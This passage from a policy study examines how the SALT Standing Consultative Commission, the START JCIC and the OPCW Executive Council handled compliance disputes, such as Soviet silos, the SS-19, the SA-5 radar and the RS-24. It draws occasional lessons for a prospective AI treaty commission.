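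The number of complaints is a poor measure of how well each side behaved. Buchheim, the American commissioner at the time of the hearing, told Senator Claiborne Pell that roughly half the discussion of compliance concerned Soviet conduct and half American, because the Soviet side insisted on about as many topics as the Americans had. His predecessor, Graybeal, thought that the Minuteman shelters were the only real Soviet concern, and that Moscow had brought up the Atlas and Titan launchers partly to match the number of American complaints. The United States had shut down all of those launchers by 1966 and sold some of the sites. Senator Church said that one in Idaho was now used to store pesticides.

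Buchheim was more sympathetic. Some of the 177 launchers were still substantially intact, and he said that Americans saw nothing wrong with leaving them out "because we are the good guys." The Soviet Union could have sent someone to look at the silos or read the county property records, but it did not accept that the agreements provided for verification that way, and insisted on national technical means.

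### Silos that might have held missiles

The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. In 1973, American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at several launch sites. The Heritage Foundation estimated that there were about 150, which would have added 9 percent to the roughly 1,618 launchers the Soviet Union was allowed to keep. The new structures reportedly closely resembled missile silos, with the same cylindrical shape, blow-away doors and type of suspension.

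Both governments agreed that new missile silos would be illegal, so the case depended on what these silos contained. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control centres, hardened against attack, from which crews would fire the missiles nearby. The two sides discussed this through 1975 and 1976 while the United States gathered more intelligence. In early 1977 the United States closed the discussion because it had concluded that the silos were used for launch control, but it kept monitoring them.

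Senator Gordon Humphrey, a critic of SALT, complained that the Soviet Union had begun the silos in 1970, that the United States had not asked about them until mid-1973, and that it took until 1977 just to accept the Soviet position. Everard, in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, a chapter of a thesis on the SCC, replies that American analysts had seen the first silos by 1972 but mistook them for ordinary missile silos. When more appeared in early 1973, the United States asked about them within six months. Everard adds that the commission held only eight regular sessions in the next four years, and that each side had to study the other's answers between sessions. Since the SCC did not take up compliance until 1975, the 1973 question probably went through another channel.

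The delay was long, but the charge that Washington simply accepted the Soviet position is weaker. The Americans had their own evidence by the time they closed the case, and the Soviet explanation could be true even though it suited Moscow. The Heritage Foundation, a critic of the commission, also found it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles where the United States was sure to notice. It objected more narrowly that the State Department had not explained what happened to the old control centres. If the Soviet Union had kept them in use, the new silos might have been free for another purpose.

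### The missile that nobody had defined

The dispute over the SS-19 could not be settled in the same way, because the two sides had never agreed on a definition of a heavy missile, and better intelligence could not change that. Article II of the Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The American negotiators had tried to define a heavy missile by its volume, but the Soviet side had refused. On the last day of the talks in May 1972, the Americans announced their own definition, under which a missile was heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest existing light missile, the Soviet SS-11, which was about 69 cubic metres. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree.

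The SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, 45 percent more than the SS-11. This size violated the American definition but not the agreement.

The two sides had agreed on a limit for silos, whose dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. This was looser than it sounds. The volume of a cylindrical silo is

$$V = \frac{\pi}{4} d^2 h$$

where $d$ is the diameter and $h$ the depth. A 15 percent increase in depth alone adds 15 percent to the volume, while the same increase in diameter adds 32 percent. If both grow by 15 percent, the volume rises by a factor of $1.15^3 \approx 1.52$. Paul Nitze, one of the negotiators, testified in 1972 that they had meant to allow the increase in only one dimension. But the limit applied to the hole, and a new missile could fill more of it than the old one had. American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had enlarged its silos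 beyond the limit.

Graybeal told the senators that the Soviet negotiators had refused the definition because they knew how large the SS-19 would be. The silo limit was meant to keep the much larger SS-9 out of silos built for the SS-11, and he said that no one should have expected it to stop the SS-19 as well. In 1972, however, Kissinger had presented the limit to Congress as a safeguard, and after the SS-19 appeared, Graybeal had to answer the charge that the missile violated the agreement "as presented to Congress." He replied that a presentation to Congress could explain an agreement's language but could not change its meaning.

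The Soviet Union first tested the missile in April 1973, but the United States did not raise it in the SCC until early 1975. Raymond McCrory, head of the CIA's SALT support staff, explained that analysts had needed time to work out its volume. The administration had also debated what to complain about, since it had no agreed text to cite. It told the Soviet side that the missile was inconsistent with the 1972 American statement.

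After some discussion the two governments moved the subject to the SALT II talks, where negotiators were already trying to define light and heavy missiles. Graybeal approved, because when two forums negotiate the same issue "you are likely to buy the same horse twice." SALT II distinguished the two classes by launch weight and throw-weight and made the SS-19 the largest permitted light missile. The Soviet Union therefore kept the missile, and the new definition never became binding because the treaty never entered into force.

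Senator John Glenn worried that the United States was about to make the same mistake again. It had announced that, based on the size of the SS-19, it would treat 90,000 kilograms of launch weight and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight as the limits for its own new light missile, and the Soviet side had said nothing. Some officials had testified that this silence meant assent. Graybeal disagreed, since silence left the Soviet Union free to take any position later. He and Buchheim thought that such statements could be useful as notice of what the United States intended to do, but did not bind anyone else. The same would be true if an American or Chinese delegation could not get the other to agree on a definition of a training run and announced its own.

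### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Americans also came to regret a statement they had made about radars. To stop countries from getting round the ABM Treaty's limits by improving their defences against aircraft, Article VI forbade giving air-defence missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter long-range ballistic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode." The treaty did not define that phrase. In April 1972 the United States announced that it would consider a radar to have been tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it took measurements of a test missile's re-entry or operated in conjunction with an interceptor test at the same range. The statement exempted radars used for safety or for instrumentation (measuring how a test went).

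In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed what seemed to be the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, tracking ballistic missiles as they came down towards an ABM test range. The Soviet Union might have been starting to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence, collecting data for a new one, or just using a precise radar to measure its missile tests. The dispute concerned both what the radar was doing and whether the treaty allowed it.

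When the Americans raised the matter, the Soviet side denied having tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and added that the treaty did not restrict the use of other radars for safety or instrumentation. The second point was very close to the exemption the United States had volunteered in 1972, in a statement that Graybeal admitted "may have hurt us." Soon afterwards, the Americans saw the activity stop.

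The Heritage Foundation reported that more than a dozen tests had taken place before the complaint, enough in its view for the Soviet Union to get the data it wanted. The State Department answered that converting the SA-5 would have required much more testing, of a different kind, along with large and visible changes to the rest of the system, and that no such changes had occurred. That makes a secret conversion unlikely, but Soviet engineers may still have learned something useful for another system. What a party gains before a halt would matter more for AI, because a developer who agrees to stop a series of training runs still has the models from the earlier ones.

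On 1 November 1978 the commission's two commissioners initialled an agreed statement that clarified the phrase and settled how a country could establish a new ABM test range. It still allowed instrumentation radars, but only if a party built them for that purpose and used them for nothing else. Under the American statement of 1972, only a radar's current use had mattered. A radar that belonged to an air-defence system could hardly qualify under the new wording, which closed the loophole the Soviet side had used to defend the SA-5 tests.

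*Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) and *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978) also explain that a phased-array instrumentation radar, which steers its beam electronically, could be located only at an ABM test range if it exceeded a set measure of power and antenna size.

The part about test ranges grew out of the Kamchatka case. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed an ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, where its test missiles landed. The treaty allowed such a radar only at a "current or additionally agreed" test range. In 1972 the Americans had given the Soviet delegation a list of ranges that omitted Kamchatka, and the delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected it. But an older ABM radar already stood there, so Moscow could argue that Kamchatka had been a current range all along. The United States accepted this, and in return the Soviet Union acknowledged that it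 had only two such ranges. Under the agreed statement of 1978, a country building a new range had to notify the other within thirty days after starting work other than excavation. The range would count as agreed once the country had given notice and cleared up any questions in the SCC.

Graybeal had doubts about defining terms too precisely. He told the senators that the other side might have designed around a numerical definition of testing in an ABM mode, while general language left more room to challenge a suspicious act. The 1978 wording avoided most of this risk because it relied mainly on what a radar was built and used for.

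The earlier statement did not end the problem entirely, and a common understanding of June 1985 built on it (Federation of American Scientists, 1985). To avoid "ambiguous situations" at test ranges, each side agreed not to launch interceptors there, or strategic missiles towards a range, while air-defence equipment at that range was operating. This rule was easier to check than the older ones, because an observer needed to know only whether a launch took place while the equipment was operating.

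### Covers, nets and shelters

The United States and the Soviet Union each accused the other of violating the same clause, which banned deliberate concealment but exempted current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul.

During 1974 the United States saw a substantial increase in concealment around Soviet strategic weapons programmes. The Heritage Foundation mentions canvas covers and planking over submarine yards on the Kola Peninsula, and similar measures at Khabarovsk. The Soviet Union replied that covering such work had been standard practice since long before the agreements. According to the State Department, the concealment had not yet prevented verification, but might have if it had increased further. By early 1975 American analysts had concluded that it was no longer increasing.

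The Heritage Foundation asked whether that meant some of the concealment was still going on. It probably was, and much of it may have been legal, because the exception allowed the Soviet Union to continue whatever it had been doing in 1972. It was therefore reasonable to apply the clause by asking whether concealment was growing, although this left the Soviet Union free to conceal a great deal.

The Soviet Union complained that the United States was deliberately concealing missile silos under large shelters. From 1962 to 1972, American work crews put up shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over Minuteman silos to keep off the weather. In 1973, while modernising and hardening the silos, the United States began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve of these were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

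The exception for current practices would have been an awkward defence for the United States, since the new shelters covered almost four times the area of the largest old ones. It replied instead that the shelters were there because of the weather, so the concealment was not deliberate. But the Soviet Union could use its satellites only to measure a shelter, not to establish why it was there. Whatever the reason, the shelter hid the work on the silo from them.

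In early 1977 the two sides confirmed a common view that neither should use shelters over silos that impeded verification, so a shelter's effect mattered more than its purpose. The United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviet side said the smaller shelters still impeded verification, and the Americans replied that they had always complied and needed to do nothing more. The Soviet side complained again in the SALT II talks in November 1978, this time because the shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead Minutemen from those for multiple-warhead Minutemen. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the parties wrote a ban on such shelters into SALT II.

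Also in early 1977, the Americans saw a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range and objected that it could hide an illegal increase in the silo's dimensions. The Soviet Union maintained that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, but it removed the net. The Heritage Foundation suspected that it did so only because its engineers had finished their work. The two governments may also have traded concessions, since the United States reduced its shelters at about the same time, but neither is known to have said so. Graybeal opposed linking cases in that way and thought each should be settled on its merits.

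### The one clear violation

The Soviet Union did break one rule outright, the deadline for dismantling old missile launchers. The Interim Agreement let it have up to 950 launchers on submarines, but every one beyond the 740th had to replace an older launcher. Under the SCC's 1974 procedures, the Soviet Union had to finish dismantling the older launchers within four months of the day the new submarine left for sea trials. In early 1976 it had to dismantle 51 old launchers and was late with 41 of them.

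Soviet officials acknowledged this in the SCC before the Americans could raise it. They blamed technical problems, promised to finish by 1 June, and accepted an American demand to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until they had finished. The State Department reported that they kept both promises, though it mentioned "minor procedural discrepancies" at some of the sites. The admission was probably difficult for Moscow; a senior intelligence officer at the hearing thought only the highest leadership could have authorised it.

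Four days before the hearing, the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson had given a different account, citing CIA documents. He wrote that the Soviet Union had been over the limit since August 1975 and had lied in June 1976, when the launchers were still standing, as they would be until October. McCrory replied that the Soviet Union had begun dismantling 34 launchers by August 1975, more than enough to make up for the new ones, and that the United States had no evidence of more operational launchers than the agreement allowed. The published transcript has deletions in the middle of this exchange and does not show what remained at the sites in June. The "discrepancies" may be the same facts that Anderson called a lie.

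Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures was at least a technical breach of the agreement they implemented. McCrory said he was not a lawyer. Graybeal, who considered the procedures legally binding, said this was the only clear violation he knew of, but he also told the committee that he knew of no Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement. His two statements are consistent only if the procedures count as separate from the agreement.

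### Did the commission bury violations?

In 1985 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called the SCC "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept." The Heritage Foundation had made a more careful version of the charge in 1978. It accepted that the Soviet Union had broken few provisions outright, but argued that the gaps in the agreements were deliberate, because Soviet negotiators had refused definitions that would have constrained weapons they were about to test. It also argued that the United States, by treating each case as a legal puzzle, had failed to see that the cases together showed a government willing to exploit any opening it could find.

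This criticism has considerable merit, and Graybeal's account of the SS-19 supports it, but it is mainly a criticism of the agreements. The commission could not enforce a definition that the Soviet Union had rejected in negotiations, and an American who called the SS-19 a violation in Geneva would have been wrong about the text. The charge of burying violations fits best where the Soviet Union may have got what it wanted before it stopped, as in the SA-5 tests, where an earlier complaint might have helped. Graybeal said that there were good reasons for the delay, but the published transcript does not give them.

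The commissioners defended the slow approach. Graybeal said that raising a case, like playing chess, required thinking two or three moves ahead, and warned that rushing to confront the Russians might backfire. But he did not want to wait once the facts were established, because delay might encourage the Soviet Union to test American resolve further. Buchheim said that the United States had no fixed criteria for deciding what to raise, but it tried to avoid trivial matters and anything that would expose its sources. Every question had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement.

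Some defenders of the SCC overstated its record. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a December 1986 opinion article by a former official of the US arms control agency, claims that the SCC satisfactorily resolved all fourteen questions. But the SCC left the dispute over the privacy of its proceedings open, and the SS-19 case ended outside the SCC, with the Soviet Union keeping its missile. Buchheim's earlier claim to Senator Charles Percy was only slightly more careful. He wrote that in every case the Soviet Union had stopped the practice or new information had allayed American concerns, but neither was true of the SS-19.

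The former official also blames the Reagan administration for wrecking the commission, and says that Weinberger ordered the American commissioner to use it only for accusations and not to explore questionable practices with the Soviet side. If so, some useful technical work evidently continued despite the order, even after the larger disputes had stalled. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported that the commission's spring 1985 session had produced two signed texts, one of them on the ABM Treaty.

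In the 1970s the commission also had help from the SALT II negotiators, who were at work for most of the period and could take over cases that needed a new rule, as they did with heavy missiles, Minuteman shelters and the Atlas and Titan launchers. After those negotiations ended, there was no other forum to take over disputes about missing definitions.

### A record written mostly by one side

Almost everything known about these cases comes from American officials. The State Department reported that it believed it had removed Soviet concerns about the Shemya radar, but there is no Soviet account to check this against. The senators also had a longer, top-secret history of each case.

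The State Department's official summary of July 1979 also left out part of what the commission had achieved. It mentioned the agreement on test ranges but not, even in its account of the SA-5, that the two sides had clarified "tested in an ABM mode" eight months earlier. Here, secrecy made the commission look less useful than it was. Everard noted that people studying the SCC had to rely on indirect evidence, because the agreed statements were still classified when he wrote.

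Some of the secret record has since become available. CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), a 386-page file released in 2003, contains minutes from June 1974, but they predate the first compliance complaints. The Ford Presidential Library has an internal paper on compliance from January 1976, two years before the first public summary and well before the campaign to ratify SALT II. Internal papers like this are a better test of the official account than further statements by the people who gave it.

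The Reagan administration could read the classified files and had every reason to reopen old cases, yet none of the seven charges in its first compliance report, in January 1984, concerned the launch-control silos, the SA-5 radar, the late dismantling or the size of the SS-19. It is therefore unlikely that the Carter administration had hidden proof of a major violation in those cases. The report did call the encryption of missile test data a violation, but under the stricter wording of SALT II. In 1979 the State Department had explained that it did not think the practice impeded verification of SALT I and had not raised it as a violation.

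## Agreeing new rules inside the treaty: the START commission

In the 1970s, the SCC could pass a missing definition to the SALT II negotiators. The START commission, the JCIC, settled more of these definitions itself. By the end of its thirty-second session in July 2008, it had numbered its agreements up to 55 and its joint statements up to 40, according to an American cable in Scoop's *JCIC-XXXII* (2008). A separate series on base boundaries had reached 29 by then, according to another cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008).

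The delegations also used a less formal kind of agreement, the coordinated plenary statement. At the closing meeting of a session, each side made a matching statement about what it would do and what it understood the other side would do. The commission made many practical fixes this way, including its most controversial one.

### An aircraft, a museum piece and some railway track

American inspectors in Russia sometimes flew to their sites in AN-12 aircraft that were not equipped to carry passengers. The United States complained about the danger, and Russia assured it through diplomatic channels that it was ending the practice. In December 1995 the American representative told the commission that his government considered the matter resolved (U.S. Department of Defense, *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative*, 1995). The case needed no new rule, so the record is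 only two or three sentences from the American side.

A second case in the same document did lead to a rule. Russian inspectors had noticed an inert mock-up of a Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile, at the museum in the Washington Navy Yard, where it had stood since 1980. START's database listed the missiles on display when the parties signed the treaty, but the United States had left this one out by mistake and promised to add it at the next update.

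The following October the parties agreed on a general practice for such displays, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statements by the United States Representative* (1996). Items on display before the treaty was signed were outside its limits, and the database listed them only to prevent confusion with later ones. A government that wanted to move one would notify the others of its type, its old and new locations, and the date. At the same session the parties confirmed that there was no charge for tapes of missile test data, but they did not reopen bills already paid.

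Base boundaries mattered more, because they determined where inspectors could go. At Bershet', a Russian base for missiles carried on trains, some track outside the exit did not appear on the site diagram. The United States dropped its questions about the base on the understanding that Russia would not use that track to base, store or maintain anything the treaty covered. The parties also decided to record boundary changes in a separate numbered series.

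The first of these, in May 1996, redrew the boundary of the maintenance facility at Teykovo, a base for road-mobile missiles. All five governments initialled the statement. The parts that Russia cut out were no longer open to inspection unless they lay inside another inspection site. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)* (2002) includes at least nine more from one day in June 1997, for American as well as former Soviet sites. For a plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine, the parties added a safeguard that kept the buildings Ukraine removed from one inspection area open to inspection as part of another. Without such a check, a government could have used a series of small boundary changes to exempt buildings from inspection.

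### Agreeing on a practice and leaving the law open

Sometimes neither side would give up its reading of the treaty. The United States believed the treaty let its inspectors measure a mobile missile's launch canister, the tube that holds the missile until it is fired, even when the canister was on its launcher. Russia had refused to allow this in some cases. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXIV* (2002), the United States settled for measuring each type of canister once a year, "without prejudice to the U.S. legal position". Russia would permit these measurements and supply photographs of the parts that linked each type of canister to its launcher.

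The parties had used the same device in 2000 for an agreement on destroying mobile missiles in stages, as Ukraine wanted to do. Russia had accused the United States of destroying its MX missiles improperly. The United States signed the agreement but added, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unilateral Statement by the United States* (2000), that it still thought the treaty's elimination rules applied only to the MX's first stage. Ukraine could proceed while the United States and Russia continued to disagree about the MX.

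This technique is useful because neither government has to admit that it was wrong. But in the canister case, the United States accepted one check a year when it believed it had the right to check at every inspection. According to the U.S. State Department's 2005 compliance report, even this arrangement was still not in operation for the SS-27, the American name for the Topol-M.

### Counting warheads under a cover

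START attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could look at the front of a deployed missile to confirm that it carried no more re-entry vehicles than that number. The inspected side could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. It had to show that any other object in the front section was not a re-entry vehicle.

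Russia affirmed this last duty in 1995, and the American delegation remarked that compliance did not require specific treaty procedures. This proved too optimistic. In 2005 the U.S. State Department found that some Russian covers were too large for inspectors to rule out extra re-entry vehicles, and that Russia had not always satisfied inspectors about the other objects. Radiation detectors sometimes helped by showing that an object was not nuclear, but START also counted non-nuclear re-entry vehicles.

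The Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged* reports that Russia made a similar complaint in the late 1990s, objecting that the United States would not allow complete inspections of its Trident II submarine missiles. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2005), the United States reaffirmed that these missiles carried no more than eight re-entry vehicles each. A leaked American cable, WikiLeaks' *cable 05GENEVA2734* (2005), records that Russia was planning a demonstration for its single-warhead SS-25 the same month, which it said it had modelled on the demonstration for the Trident. Each side wanted better access to the other's missiles, so both had a reason to find a method that worked.

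Russia held the demonstration at a missile base in February 2006, and the two sides signed a report with the measurements of the cover. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXX* (2007) contains the procedure that followed from it:

1. Russian escorts thread a wire cable through the rear frame of the cover so that nobody can take it apart unnoticed, and the inspectors seal the ends.
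2. The inspectors measure three diameters and the length of the cover.
3. The escorts tie a cord to the rear frame, the inspectors seal it, and its ends stay visible while the cover is on the missile.
4. The inspectors examine the covered front section for 15 minutes and then check all the seals.
5. They measure again and average the two results. Each average has to be within 5 percent of the figure from the demonstration.

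The demonstration cover was 229 centimetres long, for example, so a later one could differ by up to about 11 centimetres. If everything matched, the inspectors would report that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of re-entry vehicles. They would put an asterisk in the inspection form's yes-or-no field for whether there were too many, referring to a note on the method.

The parties took more than eleven years to get from the general affirmation of 1995 to these measurements. The result still fell short of certainty, as they acknowledged in the form itself. But the procedure served the original rule's purpose of stopping a government from hiding extra warheads on a missile.

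### The red section on the RS-24

Later in 2007 the commission dealt with a missile openly intended to carry more warheads. The single-warhead Topol-M was the only intercontinental missile Russia produced while START was in force. It was replacing older missiles that carried several warheads each, so the total number of warheads was going to fall steeply. Podvig and Woolf write that Russia was determined to keep that number up, and that its only practical option at the time was to put several warheads on the Topol-M.

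Podvig explained in July 2007 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2007), that START's ban on adding warheads had been holding the project back. The ban applied to any missile "of an existing or new type". The drafters had written such limits with some care. Under the treaty text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), each release manoeuvre a missile performed in a flight test counted as a re-entry vehicle, even if the missile released nothing.

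Russia first tested the RS-24 on 29 May 2007. That September the missile's chief designer, Yuri Solomonov, confirmed in an interview that it was a Topol-M with multiple warheads. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported the interview and added that it was still unclear how the missile could be compatible with START.

The commission answered on 5 December in two coordinated statements, included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007). The first covered a single mobile launcher at the Plesetsk test range, which Russia had adapted from the Topol-M to the RS-24 by replacing cabling and some boxes of launch equipment. Russia promised to list the vehicle as a test launcher for the "RS-24 ICBM prototype", open it to inspection, mark it "with paint or in a similar manner" and send the United States a photograph of the mark.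 The United States agreed that this was sufficient.

The second statement concerned the Votkinsk plant, which built the missile and had a monitored gate. Canisters for the RS-24 would leave with a removable, red-painted section at the front and a four-digit number on the left side. Russia described these as "external and functional differences". The United States accepted that the existing checks at the gate were enough to tell the canisters apart.

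The two governments did not address in either statement whether the RS-24 was a new type or how many warheads it carried. They called it a prototype throughout, and Russia's undertaking on the launcher applied only until the RS-24 became accountable under the treaty. According to Podvig and Woolf, a new type would normally have needed "functionally-related observable differences", meaning differences that inspectors could see and that came from how the missile worked. The RS-24 had none, and the launcher needed only new cables and boxes to fire it.

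### What the marks could and could not do

Marking missiles had a precedent. The first stages of the American Minuteman II and Minuteman III looked the same, and by 1995 the United States had put decals with the numerals II and III on them so that Russian inspectors could count each type. START already recognised the two missiles as separate types, so the decals only made an accepted distinction visible, whereas the paint on the RS-24 took the place of a distinction that hardly existed.

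A visible difference helps inspectors count each kind of missile, and the red section served this purpose reasonably well as long as Russia used it honestly. The requirement that a new type be substantially different was also meant to stop a government from adding warheads to an old missile and renaming it, which the red section did nothing to prevent.

One defense of the settlement is that Russia was below the treaty's overall limits. By December 2001 the four Soviet successor states together had 5,518 deployed warheads against a limit of 6,000, and Russia was still retiring old missiles. Inspections and data exchanges continued, and the United States could examine the new missile's launcher. Podvig himself had written in July 2007 that extra warheads would mostly make the Russian force look bigger.

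The timing also favoured a compromise, because START was due to expire in December 2009. Later in December 2007 the commander of Russia's missile forces estimated that the RS-24 needed about five more tests over about three years (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces). On that schedule Russia would deploy the missile only after START expired. It sent the first three to Teykovo in early 2010 and three more that December (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2011). If each carried three to six warheads, the range reported in 2007, the six missiles carried 18 to 36 in total, compared with six for the same number of single-warhead missiles.

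Podvig and Woolf base their case for military significance on the hundreds of warheads that they say Russia could not otherwise have deployed. That seems too strong, because even if the commission had held Russia to the rule, Russia could have begun its tests the day after START expired. With a programme of the same length, the first missiles would have been ready around the second half of 2012, so the settlement gained Russia about two and a half years.

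The critics nevertheless have a point about the rule. Senator Jon Kyl, a leading Republican sceptic of New START, argued in October 2009 that Moscow had "cheated", in the spirit of START if not in its letter, according to The Washington Times (2010). After START expired, Russian officials saw little need to keep distinguishing the RS-24 from the Topol-M. In November 2010 the commander of the missile forces announced that all new mobile Topol-Ms would carry multiple warheads, a modification officially named the RS-24, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010). The rule had apparently restrained Russia for years, but stopped doing so when the United States accepted the new label.

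Russia did this openly and with American consent, so it was not cheating. The two governments in effect waived a rule without admitting it. With two years of the treaty left, this was probably a reasonable concession to keep the rest of it working, but the same concession in 1995 would have removed the limit for most of START's life.

Several things made it possible. Washington chose not to press the matter, which kept it from becoming a formal compliance concern. Podvig and Woolf regard that choice as political, but the reasons for it are not public. The facts were not in dispute, so nobody had to reveal intelligence or admit to a lie. The delegations treated the missile as a prototype, which let them deal with labels and inspections, both within the commission's technical powers, without addressing the missile's legal status. The State Department published none of its annual compliance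 reports between 2005 and 2010, so the administration did not have to give Congress a public verdict on the RS-24 while START was in force.

An AI commission could defeat the purpose of a rule in the same way. The MIRI draft sets a limit ten times higher for training a new model than for further training of an old one, so a developer who could get a retrained model registered as new would get the higher limit. Inspectors could track the model by its registration number, but tracking it would not restrict what the developer did to it.

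As a precaution, a treaty could require the parties, whenever they agree on how to apply a rule to a hard case, to record the rule's purpose and say whether their solution still serves it. If it doesn't, they would have to call it an exception and give it an end date. Governments might dislike this because it would remove the vagueness that made the RS-24 settlement easy, and some useful compromises would probably fail as a result. But an openly declared exception for one missile, or one model, is easier to limit than a new reading of the rule that every other developer can cite.

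### The American findings of 2005 and the account of 2010

The commission's harder disputes were mostly about inspections and notifications. In 2005 the U.S. State Department found that Russia had met START's central limits but a significant number of long-standing issues remained unresolved, some from the treaty's first year. The United States had raised six new issues in the period and considered four of them closed.

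Its firmest finding was that Russia had driven some new launchers for road-mobile missiles to an undeclared "break-in" area more than 60 miles from the factory without reporting that they had left. A launcher came under the treaty when it first left the factory, and Russia then had five days to report it. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, discussed this and other disputes in July 2010, when the department published its next report.

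| Dispute | American finding in 2005 | Position in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers moved to an undeclared area | Russia "continues to violate" the treaty | Resolved |
| Covers on re-entry vehicles | Some prevented inspectors from confirming the count | Resolved |
| SS-25 launchers kept outside their declared areas | A violation, but the practice had ceased | Closed since 2005 |
| Measuring launch canisters | Russia denied a treaty right; arrangement only partly in operation | Not publicly specified |
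| Missile test data | Russia failed in some cases to provide what the treaty required | Not publicly specified |

In 1996 the parties had tried to prevent problems over test data by agreeing on the channels for asking and answering questions about incomplete or poor recordings. They postponed deciding on deadlines for the answers.

In an interview reported in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating* (2010), Gottemoeller said the two sides had prioritized the main issues and settled them before the New START talks began. She said the rest were minor and "went away when START went out of force". According to the Atlantic Council's *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance* (2010), the new report supported her on the two biggest disputes. But its public version did not identify the remaining issues, because the two governments had agreed to keep them confidential,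 so outsiders could not check whether they were minor.

Gottemoeller also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 report, in which the United States used the word "violate" about the launchers and also called the failure to provide test data a violation. She may have meant that nobody alleged a breach of the central limits, since she told another interviewer that cheating "implies intent to undermine a treaty" (quoted in Collina and Crail, 2010, *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*). That is a fair distinction, but a government can break a notification rule without that intent, and the 2005 report found that Russia had broken one.

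Both sides of the American debate had in mind the Senate vote on New START, which Gottemoeller was trying to win. The Washington Times, which had obtained the report early, wrote that Russia had kept violating START until it expired. But the passage it quoted referred only to unresolved "compliance issues" and attributed a number of them to different interpretations of the inspection rules.

Moscow did not agree that everything important was settled, and published its own report in August 2010. It complained that the United States had converted five missile silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to hold missile defence interceptors, and had not shown conclusively that its converted B-1 bombers could never carry nuclear weapons again. In December 1995, the United States had announced that it believed another question about B-1s was resolved. When the commission's records include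 a statement that an issue is resolved, it may express only the view of the government that wrote it.

The silo complaint led to a new rule only in START's successor, New START, which prohibited further conversions of missile silos to hold interceptors. Collina and Crail report that American officials gave the Russian complaint as one of the main reasons for the ban.

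## Deciding among many states: the OPCW Executive Council

Unlike a government in the Soviet-American commissions, which could refuse any proposal, a member of the OPCW can be outvoted. Its Executive Council can make demands of a government by a two-thirds majority, and the Conference of all the members can suspend that government's voting rights if it ignores them. Both bodies have used these powers against Syria. They have also handled questions about the rules themselves, such as how dilute a dangerous chemical must be before a factory can stop reporting it. These questions are probably the closest match in arms control to the borderline cases an AI commission would face.

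### Article IX, step by step

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out what a government can do when it doubts another's compliance. It keeps the SCC's useful word "ambiguous" and adds deadlines.

1. The government asks the other one directly. The other has ten days to send enough information to answer the doubt, and has to explain how the information does so.
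2. It can also ask through the Council, which forwards the request within 24 hours. The other government again has ten days, and the Council passes on its answer within 24 hours.
3. If the answer seems inadequate, the asking government can have the Council try again. The Council may call for a group of experts to study all the available data and write a factual report.
4. If that fails too, the government can request a special session of the Council. The states involved may take part even if they have no seat.
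5. After 60 days without a solution, or sooner if the matter is urgent, it can request a special session of the Conference.

In the last two steps, the Council and the Conference can recommend any measure they think appropriate. The duty to explain is a small improvement on the SCC, where each side supplied whatever it thought necessary.

The strongest tool in Article IX is the challenge inspection. A government can request an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, by sending its reasons to the Council and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's inspectors. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority, and can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Its deliberations may not delay the inspection.

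The host can propose a different perimeter within 24 hours of the team's arrival, and if the two sides still disagree after another 72 hours at the site, the host's version becomes final. That version has to enclose the whole area in the request, so the host can't use it to leave out a building. But a host could draw the line so wide that inspectors would not know where to look, as Greengarden (2020) explains in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The host can also remove sensitive papers and equipment from view.

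Four and a half days could therefore pass between the first notice and the inspectors' first look inside. For chemical weapons this may be tolerable, because traces last. In August 2025, eight months after the Assad government fell, a sample from an undeclared Syrian site still tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). A data centre's operator, however, could erase a model and its training logs in a few hours.

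After the visit, the team reports the facts and how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right to request a visit. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay part of the cost.

### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

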